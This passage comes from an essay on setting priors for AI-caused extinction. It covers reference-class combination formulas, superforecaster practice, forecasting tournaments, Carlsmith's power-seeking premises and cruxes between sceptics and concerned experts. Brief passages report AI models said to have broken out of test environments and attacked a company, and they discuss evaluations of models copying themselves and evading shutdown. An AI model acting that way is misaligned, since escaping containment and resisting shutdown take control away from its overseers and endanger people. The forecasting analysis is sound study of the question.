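If we use Freitas-Groff's ranges instead of his means, the range for threatening inventions, 0.61% to 6.33%, conflicts with the range for known extinction threats, 0 to 0.056%. The range for more capable species, 0 to 67%, contains both and so conflicts with neither. The shortest permitted interval is therefore 0 to 6.33%. Oddly, the species class has no influence on this result because its range is so wide.

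Kyburg's strength rule makes sense when a vague statistic is just a less accurate measurement. According to *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, he designed it for conflicts between specificity and accuracy. But the species range is wide because people disagree about which newcomers to count, and many of them worry about its upper end.

In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn also objects to how Kyburg's method combines classes. If 60% of one class and 70% of another have some trait, the method puts the chance that a member of both has it between 60% and 70%. Thorn thinks the chance should be higher than 70%, because each class is a separate reason to expect the trait.

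### Pollock's formula

Medical tests show how separate reasons can add up. Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a positive result on either of two tests raises the chance to 40%. A patient who tests positive on both should have a chance above 40%, but any average of the two figures is 40%. A formula in Pollock's *Joint Probabilities* gives 80%.

The formula uses three rates. The rate of the outcome is r in one class and s in the other, and a is the background rate, meaning the rate in the wider population from which both classes come. The formula follows from multiplying odds:

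- Before the forecaster considers either class, the odds are a/(1 − a).
- Membership of the class with rate r changes the odds to r/(1 − r). Its likelihood ratio is therefore r/(1 − r) divided by a/(1 − a).
- Membership of the class with rate s has a likelihood ratio of s/(1 − s) divided by a/(1 − a).

If the classes are *conditionally independent*, the forecaster can multiply the background odds by both likelihood ratios:

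odds = r/(1 − r) × s/(1 − s) × (1 − a)/a

Turning these odds back into a probability gives Pollock's formula:

p = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs)

Conditional independence requires that, among cases that end in catastrophe, members of one class are as likely as nonmembers to belong to the other. The same must be true among cases that do not end in catastrophe.

Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, argues by counting possibilities that people may assume independence when they have no information to the contrary. For example, 99% of the subsets of a set of 10 million objects contain very nearly 5 million objects. Similarly, in nearly all the ways to arrange two classes in a large population so that they have the rates r, s and a, the rate in the intersection is close to the formula's answer. This is a reasonable way to guess when people know nothing else about the classes. It is less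 persuasive for AI, because people know quite a lot about why inventions and species turn out as they do.

### The background rate

Suppose AI belongs to one class with a 6% rate of catastrophe and another with a rate of 0.1%. The combined probability depends heavily on the background rate:

| Background rate | Effect of the 6% class on the odds | Effect of the 0.1% class on the odds | Combined probability |
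|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 0.57 | × 0.009 | 0.06% |
| 1% | × 6.3 | × 0.1 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | × 64 | × 1 | 6% |
| 0.01% | × 640 | × 10 | 39% |

If the background rate is 0.01%, both classes are more dangerous than usual, so each raises the estimate and the combined result is higher than either class's rate. If the background rate is 10%, both are safer than usual and the result is lower than either rate. A class with a rate of 0.1% can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on the background rate.

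With more classes, the result is even more sensitive to the background rate. For the three classes in the running example, the forecaster multiplies the three odds and divides by the square of the background odds. The prior is 0.16% if the background rate is 1%, 13.7% if it is 0.1%, and 94% if it is 0.01%.

The background rate is hard to agree on because estimating it requires another reference class. Sevilla and Erdil's rule gave either 0.025% or 38% for extinction within fifty years, depending on the starting date. In the two-class example, the combined probability is about 20% with a background rate of 0.025% and about 0.01% with a rate of 38%.

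Thorn avoids this choice. He imagines drawing one member from each class and keeping only the pairs in which both have the trait or neither does. His estimate is the share of the remaining pairs in which both have it. For example, if 60% of the people in a building's south-facing apartments own a car and 40% of those on the third floor do, the estimate for someone in a south-facing apartment on the third floor is 50%. This method always gives the same result as Pollock's formula with a background rate of 50%.

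Thorn objects that Pollock's formula gives strange results when the background rate is extreme. With a background rate of 1%, two classes with rates of 50% combine to give 99%. That result is correct if the classes are independent, since membership in each multiplies the odds by 99. His objection is stronger when the background is the set of all objects, as in his example of gun owners, who are a tiny fraction of everything that exists. A narrower background, such as all adults, would avoid that problem.

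For extinction, 50% is no better a neutral starting point here than it was for extremising. Starting from 50%, the rates of 6% and 0.1% combine to about 0.006%.

The class rates also have to be consistent with the background rate. With a background of 0.1%, the formula multiplies the odds of extinction by 41 if AI is classed as a threatening invention, even though no invention has ever caused extinction. This happens because Freitas-Groff's rate of 3.94% comes from a prior centred on 50%. If the forecaster instead used a prior centred on 0.1% with the weight of one case, nine harmless categories of invention would lower the rate to 0.01%. The combined prior for the three classes would then fall from 13.7% to 0.04%.

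The species rate has a different problem, because it counts the extinctions of other animals. Their natural extinction rate, based on the earlier figure for mammals, is roughly 0.005% in fifty years. The arrival of a more capable species multiplies the odds of extinction by about 1,400 if that is the background rate, but by only 72 if the background rate is 0.1%. A forecaster could defend either figure, and they lead to very different priors.

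### Whether the classes are separate evidence

Pollock tested the formula by showing 13 people 100 paragraphs, for five seconds each, and asking them to look for the words "box" and "cat". He then used each person's record to predict how often a word was absent when neither of two people had seen it. On average, the observed frequency was 99.5% of the predicted one. This is a fairly easy test. "Box" was absent from 60% of the paragraphs and "cat" from 65%, so the frequencies were bound to be high and had little room to differ from the predictions.

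Independence is also more plausible for observers and medical tests than for the AI classes. A disease causes the test results, and two unrelated tests usually make separate errors. In the AI case, the features that define the classes would help cause or prevent the catastrophe. Pollock gives the example of a person who has been both poisoned and shot, either of which could cause death. If we know that the person died and was shot, we have less reason to suspect poison. He concludes that in such cases the formula gives only an upper limit.

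That conclusion assumes that the causes act separately. But being an invention might make a capable newcomer more dangerous, since people would install it all over the world themselves. Or it might make the newcomer safer, because its designers could leave out the competitive drives that evolution gave to animals. So the formula could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Shared causes lead to double counting. Suppose two classes both have a rate of 6% and the background rate is 1%. The formula gives 29%, but if the two classes are really one class under different names, the right answer is still 6%. Double counting can also make the estimate too low. With the same background rate, two classes with rates of 0.1% combine to give 0.01%. But if both rates are low because humans are numerous and live all over the world, the second class adds no new information and the answer should stay at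 0.1%.

Pollock corrects for this by multiplying the combined odds by α/β. α is the share of catastrophes in the second class that also belong to the first, divided by the share of all catastrophes that belong to the first. β is the same ratio for cases without a catastrophe. If the two classes are identical, the correction exactly cancels the effect of counting the same class twice.

Nobody can calculate this correction for AI. Engineered pathogens are both threatening inventions and known extinction threats, but neither class contains a human extinction from which to estimate α. No past invention was also a more capable species, so for that pair of classes α and β would both be zero and α/β would be undefined.

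Pollock's other remedy is to divide the cases into groups within which independence is more plausible, then combine the results. A forecaster might separate AI that pursues its own goals from AI that does not. But the capable newcomers in the species class were all animals with their own goals, so that class provides no rate for AI without them.

Pollock proves that two classes can be independent with respect to two different outcomes only if the rates happen to satisfy a particular equation. Applying the formula to both human extinction and AI takeover therefore usually means making incompatible assumptions about how much the classes overlap.

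The formula is not a good replacement for averaging in the running example because the forecaster would have to guess so many inputs. But it does show that there is no particular reason to expect an average to be right when the classes are overlapping descriptions. The linear pool can still make sense if its weights are the probabilities that AI's true rate is close to each class's rate, but then the forecaster should also give some weight to rates above 6.69% and below 0.0054%.

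### Many predictions and a single event

Roth and Tolbert give a procedure for correcting rival models that make many predictions, such as the hospital's two readmission models. The analyst finds the cases where the predictions differ by more than, say, 5 percentage points, and divides them into two groups by which model predicts the higher risk. If the models disagree this much about at least 5% of all cases, one of the groups contains at least 2.5% of all cases. The models' average predictions for that group are more than 5 points apart, so the actual frequency must be more than 2.5 points away from at least one of them. The analyst corrects that model, which makes it more accurate, and repeats the process.

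The corrections must eventually stop because a model's squared error cannot fall below zero. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points would be enough for two reasonably accurate models to agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. Most of the disagreement about extinction priors is over differences smaller than 5 points. By the same formula, agreement to within 1 point on 99% of cases would take about 9.5 million data points.

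Even then, the models may disagree by any amount about the remaining cases. A single event, such as the arrival of superhuman AI, can always be one of those cases, so the method doesn't solve the problem for individual cases. Two forecasters could agree about nearly everything they can check and still give probabilities of 0.6% and 39% for an AI catastrophe.

A similar limit applies to calibration. Höltgen defines a set of predictions as calibrated if their probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. A set with only one event can meet this standard only if the prediction is 0% or 100%. A forecaster could put human extinction in a set with 999 other events, but raising its probability from 0.6% to 39% would raise the expected total by only about 0.4 events. Höltgen also shows that calibrated predictions reliably guide decisions when the events in each set matter equally to the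 person deciding, but few other events matter as much as human extinction.

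## How superforecasters blend base rates with case-specific arguments

Superforecasters combine base rates with case-specific arguments mainly by judgement, without a formula like those in the previous sections. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments in which thousands of people gave probabilities for questions such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, a team in the tournaments led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, gave the name "superforecasters" to roughly the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each year.

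### The procedure

Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from a book Tetlock co-wrote, in which a forecaster must estimate the probability that a family called the Renzettis owns a pet. A superforecaster first looks up the share of American households that own a pet, about 62%, and only then uses what is known about the family to move that figure up or down.

Harder questions take more steps:

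1. Find several base rates. Someone forecasting in 2019 whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer could count launches since the last one in 2017, which gives zero, or over a longer period, which gives a higher rate.
2. Settle on a starting value, for example by averaging the rates or by favouring the class that fits best.
3. Adjust the starting value for what is special about the case.
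4. Compare the result with other people's forecasts and the reasons they give.
5. Revise the forecast as news comes in.

When there is too little history for a base rate, some forecasters use a rule. Nuño Sempere, who was at the top of the leaderboard when he spoke to the RAND Forecasting Initiative for *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, falls back on a Laplace prior. Sevilla and Erdil adapted this kind of rule for events that have never happened.

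The third step needs restraint, because details about a case are often more vivid than informative. *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* describes how the economist Larry Summers expected his research assistants to suffer from the planning fallacy. He doubled their time estimates and moved to the next unit of time, so one hour became two days. If an assistant surprised him by finishing on time, he reduced the correction for that person.

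There is some evidence for the last step. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 people's forecasts of 199 events and found that those who updated more often were more accurate. This is partly because each forecast was scored every day until the forecaster changed it, so people who updated often got credit for news that others had missed.

A forecaster who reaches 3.55% in the running example has finished the first two steps. Suppose they then judge that the AI-specific evidence, taken together, is half as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Their odds fall from 0.037 to 0.018, which is a probability of 1.8%. If an equally well-informed colleague says 5%, the two might average their estimates and settle on 3.4%.

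The procedure does not specify how far to adjust or how much to concede to a colleague. Forecasters can learn this from their scores on short-run questions, but nobody gets that feedback on human extinction. The procedure also does not specify how to average the starting rates. For the three AI classes, one method gives 3.55% and another gives 0.54%.

### Comparison classes in written explanations

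In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested whether training makes people better forecasters by randomly assigning members of the Good Judgment Project to receive it or not. The training took less than an hour and covered comparison classes (another name for reference classes), averaging and common biases. Trained forecasters were 6% to 12% more accurate than untrained ones, depending on the year.

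The experiment cannot show which part of the training helped, because everyone in the trained group received all of it. But in the fourth year, the researchers asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used in each explanation. Comparison classes were the only principle significantly linked to better accuracy. Forecasts explained with them averaged a standardised error score of 0.17, compared with 0.42 for all forecasts explained with a ticked principle and 0.49 for those explained by untrained forecasters.

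Two of the principles were associated with worse forecasts. One was reviewing past mistakes, probably because people review mistakes after making them. The other was considering other perspectives, which seems to count against the fourth step of the procedure. But the project also found that randomly assigning some people to work in teams improved accuracy about twice as much as training did, so hearing from other forecasters seems to help.

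People often misremember how they reached a judgement, so Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. They trained a program on 200 explanations, half of which used a comparison class, to estimate the probability that any other explanation used one. The program relied heavily on words such as "year", "last" and "average".

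Researchers applied the program to two sets of forecasters. Among 485 people recruited through an online work platform for a 2019 tournament, the correlation between using comparison classes and accuracy was 0.18. In the Good Judgment data, which covered 69,263 forecasts over four years, it was 0.32. In the year when forecasters also ticked boxes, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, compared with 0.15 for the ticked boxes.

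A correlation of 0.32 means that the use of comparison classes accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. The correlation could also reflect another trait of the forecasters, since careful people may both look up base rates and do other things well. Longer explanations tended to score higher too, although length predicted accuracy less well. A program that looks for dates and averages may also partly detect any use of past data, whether or not the writer considered which cases are comparable.

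Accurate forecasters also weighed opposing arguments against each other more. The correlation between this habit and accuracy was 0.20 in the first set and 0.28 in the second, about as strong as for comparison classes. The best forecasters therefore seem to use both the outside and the inside view. But these questions usually closed within a year, and many covered things with long records, such as elections and prices.

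### Telling language models to weight several classes

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested combining reference classes more directly in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They asked four 2024 language models 100 yes-or-no questions about events later that year. In one of their 37 experimental prompts, they told the model to list reference classes, estimate the probability for each, and average the estimates, giving more weight to classes that were more informative about the case. They compared the resulting forecasts with the models' answers to a plain request for a forecast.

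The weighted classes improved the average Brier score by 0.004, too little to distinguish from chance. The models' average scores across all prompts were between 0.21 and 0.23, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 | Only in a simpler analysis |
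| Start from one base rate, then adjust | −0.011 | Only in a simpler analysis |
| Weight several reference classes | −0.004 | No |
| Start from a prior and update it with Bayes' rule | +0.030 | Yes |

With the Bayesian prompt, the models' forecasts were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request, and they were less accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models were imitating the form of Bayesian reasoning without doing it properly. In a second experiment, combining the base-rate instruction with a request to reason step by step made no difference.

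The results give little support to weighting several classes, but they are not strong evidence against it. The models tested were barely better than a coin toss on many of the questions, and newer ones are much more capable. Reference classes were also of little use for some questions, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later. The Bayesian prompt made forecasts worse, so a more formal method will not necessarily give a better forecast.

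### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI and fields such as nuclear war and pandemics forecast threats to humanity in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, over four stages, they worked in teams to refine their own forecasts and written arguments. The organisers offered prizes for good arguments.

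Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| AI-caused outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

"Extinction" here included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. One team argued that to cause extinction by this definition, an AI would have to hunt down people who were no threat to it, since two million people live in the Sahara and uncontacted peoples alone number about 10,000.

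Some teams referred to a base rate. One thought the logistics made extinction very unlikely even on "the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". It also called the death of a tenth of humanity "a very low probability event based on the base rate". The quoted passages don't give the rate or its reference class, so a reader can't tell whether the team was thinking of wars, inventions or something else.

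Other teams used the record of past predictions as a base rate for claims about when advanced AI will arrive. One wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism", and another mentioned bold forecasts by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that had not come true. Some forecasters with higher estimates also took an outside view, but they extrapolated from improvements in data processing over the previous 78 years.

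One team drew optimism from other species, expecting an AI to have no more reason to exterminate people in remote places than to exterminate all the world's raccoons. Worried forecasters usually compare humanity with mammoths. Both animals belong to the class of species that met humans, so forecasters who choose that class must still decide which animal humanity resembles.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds after comparing forecasts, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others. Several participants said in the comments that the discussions were slow and thin. A commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

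Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, and 0.24% among the best fifth of AI experts. This is only weak evidence for low estimates, because the expert group had five members and superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom may already know one another's views.

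The exact figures may also be unreliable. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but the tournament did not measure it.

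### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters had underestimated it more:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
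|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen.

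Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which supports the advice to compare forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

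The sceptics' default, that the world usually changes slowly, therefore worked well on most questions and badly on AI. It is also less precise than it sounds, because two forecasters can both rely on the past and still disagree about AI if one expects no change and the other expects a fast trend to continue.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of existential risk were all close to zero.

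We could still try to use the AI results to reweight the groups, as in Bayesian model averaging. If we treat the two medians for extinction by 2100 as rival models with equal weight, their average is 1.7%. The experts gave the four AI outcomes about 2.5 times as much probability on average as the superforecasters did. If we count the outcomes as one piece of evidence, because they all reflect faster progress, the experts' weight rises to about 72% and the average to 2.3%. If we count them as four independent pieces, the likelihood ratio is about 65 and the average is almost 3%.

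That calculation assumes that people who are right about benchmarks are also right about extinction, and the near-zero correlations don't support that assumption. It also leaves out the climate questions. The two groups are about equally accurate overall, so general forecasting skill gives little reason to change the weights.

### What errors about pace imply for the prior

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which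 had been solved at the time.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI settled the question in November 2026, about a year after the forecasts came out. A forecast of 60% by the end of 2040 was not wrong just because the event happened, but at a steady rate it implies only about a 6% chance in the first year.

Forecasters' errors about the pace of AI may be a reason to raise estimates of catastrophe. Those who expected slow progress presumably also expected dangerous AI to arrive late, perhaps after 2100. If it arrives sooner, more of the risk falls before that date, and people have less time to learn how to control it. The errors are also direct evidence against assuming by default that AI will change slowly, at least in its capabilities.

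The tournament's follow-up survey gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It asked about extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070:

| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
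| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

When superforecasters assume that AGI arrives by 2070, their estimate for 2100 more than quadruples, but the experts' estimate is still six times as high. The increase may be partly due to the wording. The AGI question did not specify that AI had to cause human extinction, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1%.

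On the other reading, the errors are weak evidence about the base rate of catastrophe. A mathematics benchmark measures what AI can do, whereas the rates in the running example concern what happens after a powerful newcomer or invention arrives. For example, the number of species that died out after humans reached Australia does not depend on whether AI wins a gold medal in 2025 or 2045.

Both readings can be right, because they apply to different probabilities. Suppose a forecaster keeps a 3.55% prior for extinction in the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, but raises the chance of arrival by 2050 from 30% to 80%. Arrival by 2050 then adds about 2.8 percentage points to the risk of extinction by 2100, up from about 1.1. To change the prior, the forecaster would need a further argument, for example that fast progress makes errors harder to correct.

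The next large set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.

### Good Judgment's forecasts on Carlsmith's premises

Superforecasters sometimes split a hard question into parts and estimate each one separately. Joe Carlsmith did this for AI in a report that divides existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true. His employer, Open Philanthropy, then paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 to have superforecasters review the report and give their own probabilities. They worked alone, then discussed their views on a shared platform, and last updated their forecasts in May 2023.

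Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, sets their medians beside his own:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 58% |
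| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. If they had accepted his figures for the last three, their estimate would have been about 10%, twice his. They differed from him mainly in expecting people to contain the damage. Replacing only their 5% for disempowerment with his 40% would multiply their estimate by eight.

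The outside view may have had the most influence here. Governments and companies have dealt with many serious accidents, and none has led to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. The published medians do not show whether the superforecasters reasoned this way. The last premise is different because it is largely about what counts as a catastrophe, and a good forecasting record gives someone no special authority on that.

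Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the six premises gives about 0.2%, but their direct estimate of the overall risk was 1%. Medians from different people need not multiply to the median overall estimate. People may also not fully assume that the earlier premises are true when they estimate a later one, which makes the product too low. It is useful to ask for both numbers because a gap between them can reveal this kind of error.

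The same superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. That is six times their overall estimate for 2070, but it assumes AGI arrives by then and covers another 130 years.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly in response. He had read some of the reviews and did not find their arguments persuasive, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such long-run questions, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. He accepts that he had to lower it a little, since higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident in his view. But he suspects that good forecasters' main advantage may be in how they weigh considerations, which their written arguments may not reveal.

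## How much of the spread in published estimates comes from the default

Published estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of hundreds. Two forecasters may disagree because they started from different defaults, because they drew different conclusions from the evidence about AI, or for both reasons. On a logarithmic scale, the two parts of an estimate add up:

log(final odds) = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

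The likelihood ratio here covers everything the forecaster knows that is specific to AI. Two people's final odds can therefore differ because of their priors, their likelihood ratios, or both, and the differences multiply. If one person's final odds are 100 times another's, their priors might differ by a factor of 100 while they agree about the evidence, or their priors and likelihood ratios might each differ by a factor of 10.

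Splitting an estimate this way requires two of the three numbers, but people usually publish only the final one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes several final estimates from a public row in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given 10% to 20% for extinction caused by AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly". Axios reports no starting point for any of them. The figures also cover different outcomes and periods, so part of the spread may not reflect disagreement.

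### What the 2023 study found

The 2023 study of 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants is the most detailed attempt to explain such a gap. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in April and May, the participants read background material, argued in an online forum and held one-on-one video calls with people from the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

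Over that time, the sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the groups' odds fell from about 333 to 208. Arguments made during the project explain only part of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release.

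The disagreement doesn't seem to come mainly from misunderstanding, since in a survey at the end, each side listed the other side's best arguments much as the other side did. It is also not unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without convergence. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025) asked scholars who had completed them in other fields whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

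The researchers chose people who disagreed. The sceptics had all put AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and the researchers expected the concerned group to put existential catastrophe above 10%. Two people at 1% and 10% would already differ by a factor of 11 in odds. The factor of 208 therefore describes two selected groups, not opinion in general.

Estimates also varied widely within each group. The sceptics' final figures ran from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of about 20,000 in odds, and the concerned group's ran from 2.4% to 55%, a factor of about 50. Although the sceptics broadly shared the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, some of their estimates were much further apart than the two groups' medians.

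### Two explanations of the same gap

A difference in defaults could produce the whole gap, depending on which defaults the two groups used. In the running example, the odds for more capable species are about 1,330 times those for known extinction threats but less than twice those for threatening inventions. If the sceptics had started from inventions and the concerned group from species, their priors would have been nearly the same, and almost all of the gap would have to come from the evidence.

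The table shows two ways to arrive at the groups' final estimates:

| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| Prior, if the defaults differed | 0.025% | 6.69% |
| Likelihood ratio needed | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Prior, if the default was the same | 3.55% | 3.55% |
| Likelihood ratio needed | 1/31 | 6.8 |

In the first explanation, the sceptics start from the fifty-year rate implied by 200,000 years of human survival, and the concerned group starts from the species rate. Both groups then conclude that the evidence about AI makes a catastrophe a few times more likely, and they nearly agree on how many times. In the second, both groups start from the equally weighted prior but draw opposite conclusions from the evidence. The numbers are only illustrative, because these priors concern extinction within fifty years rather than existential catastrophe by 2100.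 But the final estimates fit both explanations equally well, so more precise estimates would not help to choose between them.

The 22 participants' continued disagreement does not prove that their priors differed. Under a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, rational Bayesians cannot disagree if they have the same prior and common knowledge of each other's estimates and rationality. The disagreement would therefore prove that the participants' priors differed if they met the theorem's other conditions. However, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that it is hard to make people's honest estimates common knowledge, and that some writers doubt the theorem's relevance to practical disagreements. In the 2023 study, neither group had much confidence in the other's reasoning, so they could have kept disagreeing even if they had started with the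 same prior.

### How much the cruxes would close the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change someone's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much each answer would be expected to reduce the disagreement in each of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

One of the best cruxes was about METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. For this crux, the median pair was a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

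| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If a group finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If no group does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers weighted the two possible answers using the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which comes to about 22%. They report an expected gap of 21.48 points, 5.35% smaller than before. Averaging the gaps in the table gives a slightly different figure, about 21.7, because the study's measure uses logarithmic scores instead of plain differences. By either method, resolving the crux would close about a twentieth of the gap. The gap narrows if nobody finds the abilities, because Yael becomes less worried, but it widens if someone does find them.

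Conditional forecasts like these also show how strongly a person would react to a piece of evidence, separately from their starting probability. The finding's likelihood ratio is the new odds divided by the old ones, about 1.5 for Yael and 1.1 for Blake, so both would treat it as weak evidence.

The finding would move the median sceptic from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 10, and leave the median concerned participant at 25%. But the median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, so it contributes little to the expected convergence.

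Among questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. For the sceptics, it was more informative to know whether the median superforecaster would come to give at least a 5% chance of extinction.

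Rosenberg and colleagues think people would react this way mainly because they would assume their peers had seen something convincing. That is reasonable, but it also means the 11 estimates in each group may not be independent. Some of the spread between the groups may come from whom people listen to.

### Where the cruxes stood in December 2026

Most of the cruxes are still open, but the one about whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems by 2030 has almost certainly resolved yes. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic gave it 20%. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports that AI has since made major breakthroughs across mathematics and computer science. Neither group had expected the answer to matter much. The concerned group's median risk estimate would be 20% after a yes and 23.75% after a no, and the sceptics' would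 be close to 0.1% either way. Both groups could therefore be wrong about the mathematics and keep almost the same view of the risk.

The METR question seems to remain open. Robins describes worrying incidents in which AI models broke out of their test environments and attacked another company, but the crux requires an evaluation group to conclude that models can do all three things on the list.

There is little sign of the changes of mind that each group would find most informative. Axios reports that Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers, wrote in September 2026 that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment. Robins reports that superforecasters in 2026 gave a median probability of 2.4% to an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median for extinction should be lower, so it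 is probably well below 5%.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 2.13% for nearly the same event. The two panels had different members, so the comparison is rough. But the estimate seems to have changed very little over four years in which AI advanced faster than superforecasters expected.

### Evidence that the defaults differed

Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups started with different priors, and the participants' explanations support this. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, one did so after learning more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose, so that person's estimate evidently depended partly on the species comparison. This is the study's most direct evidence that a reference class affected a final number, but it concerns one person out of 22.

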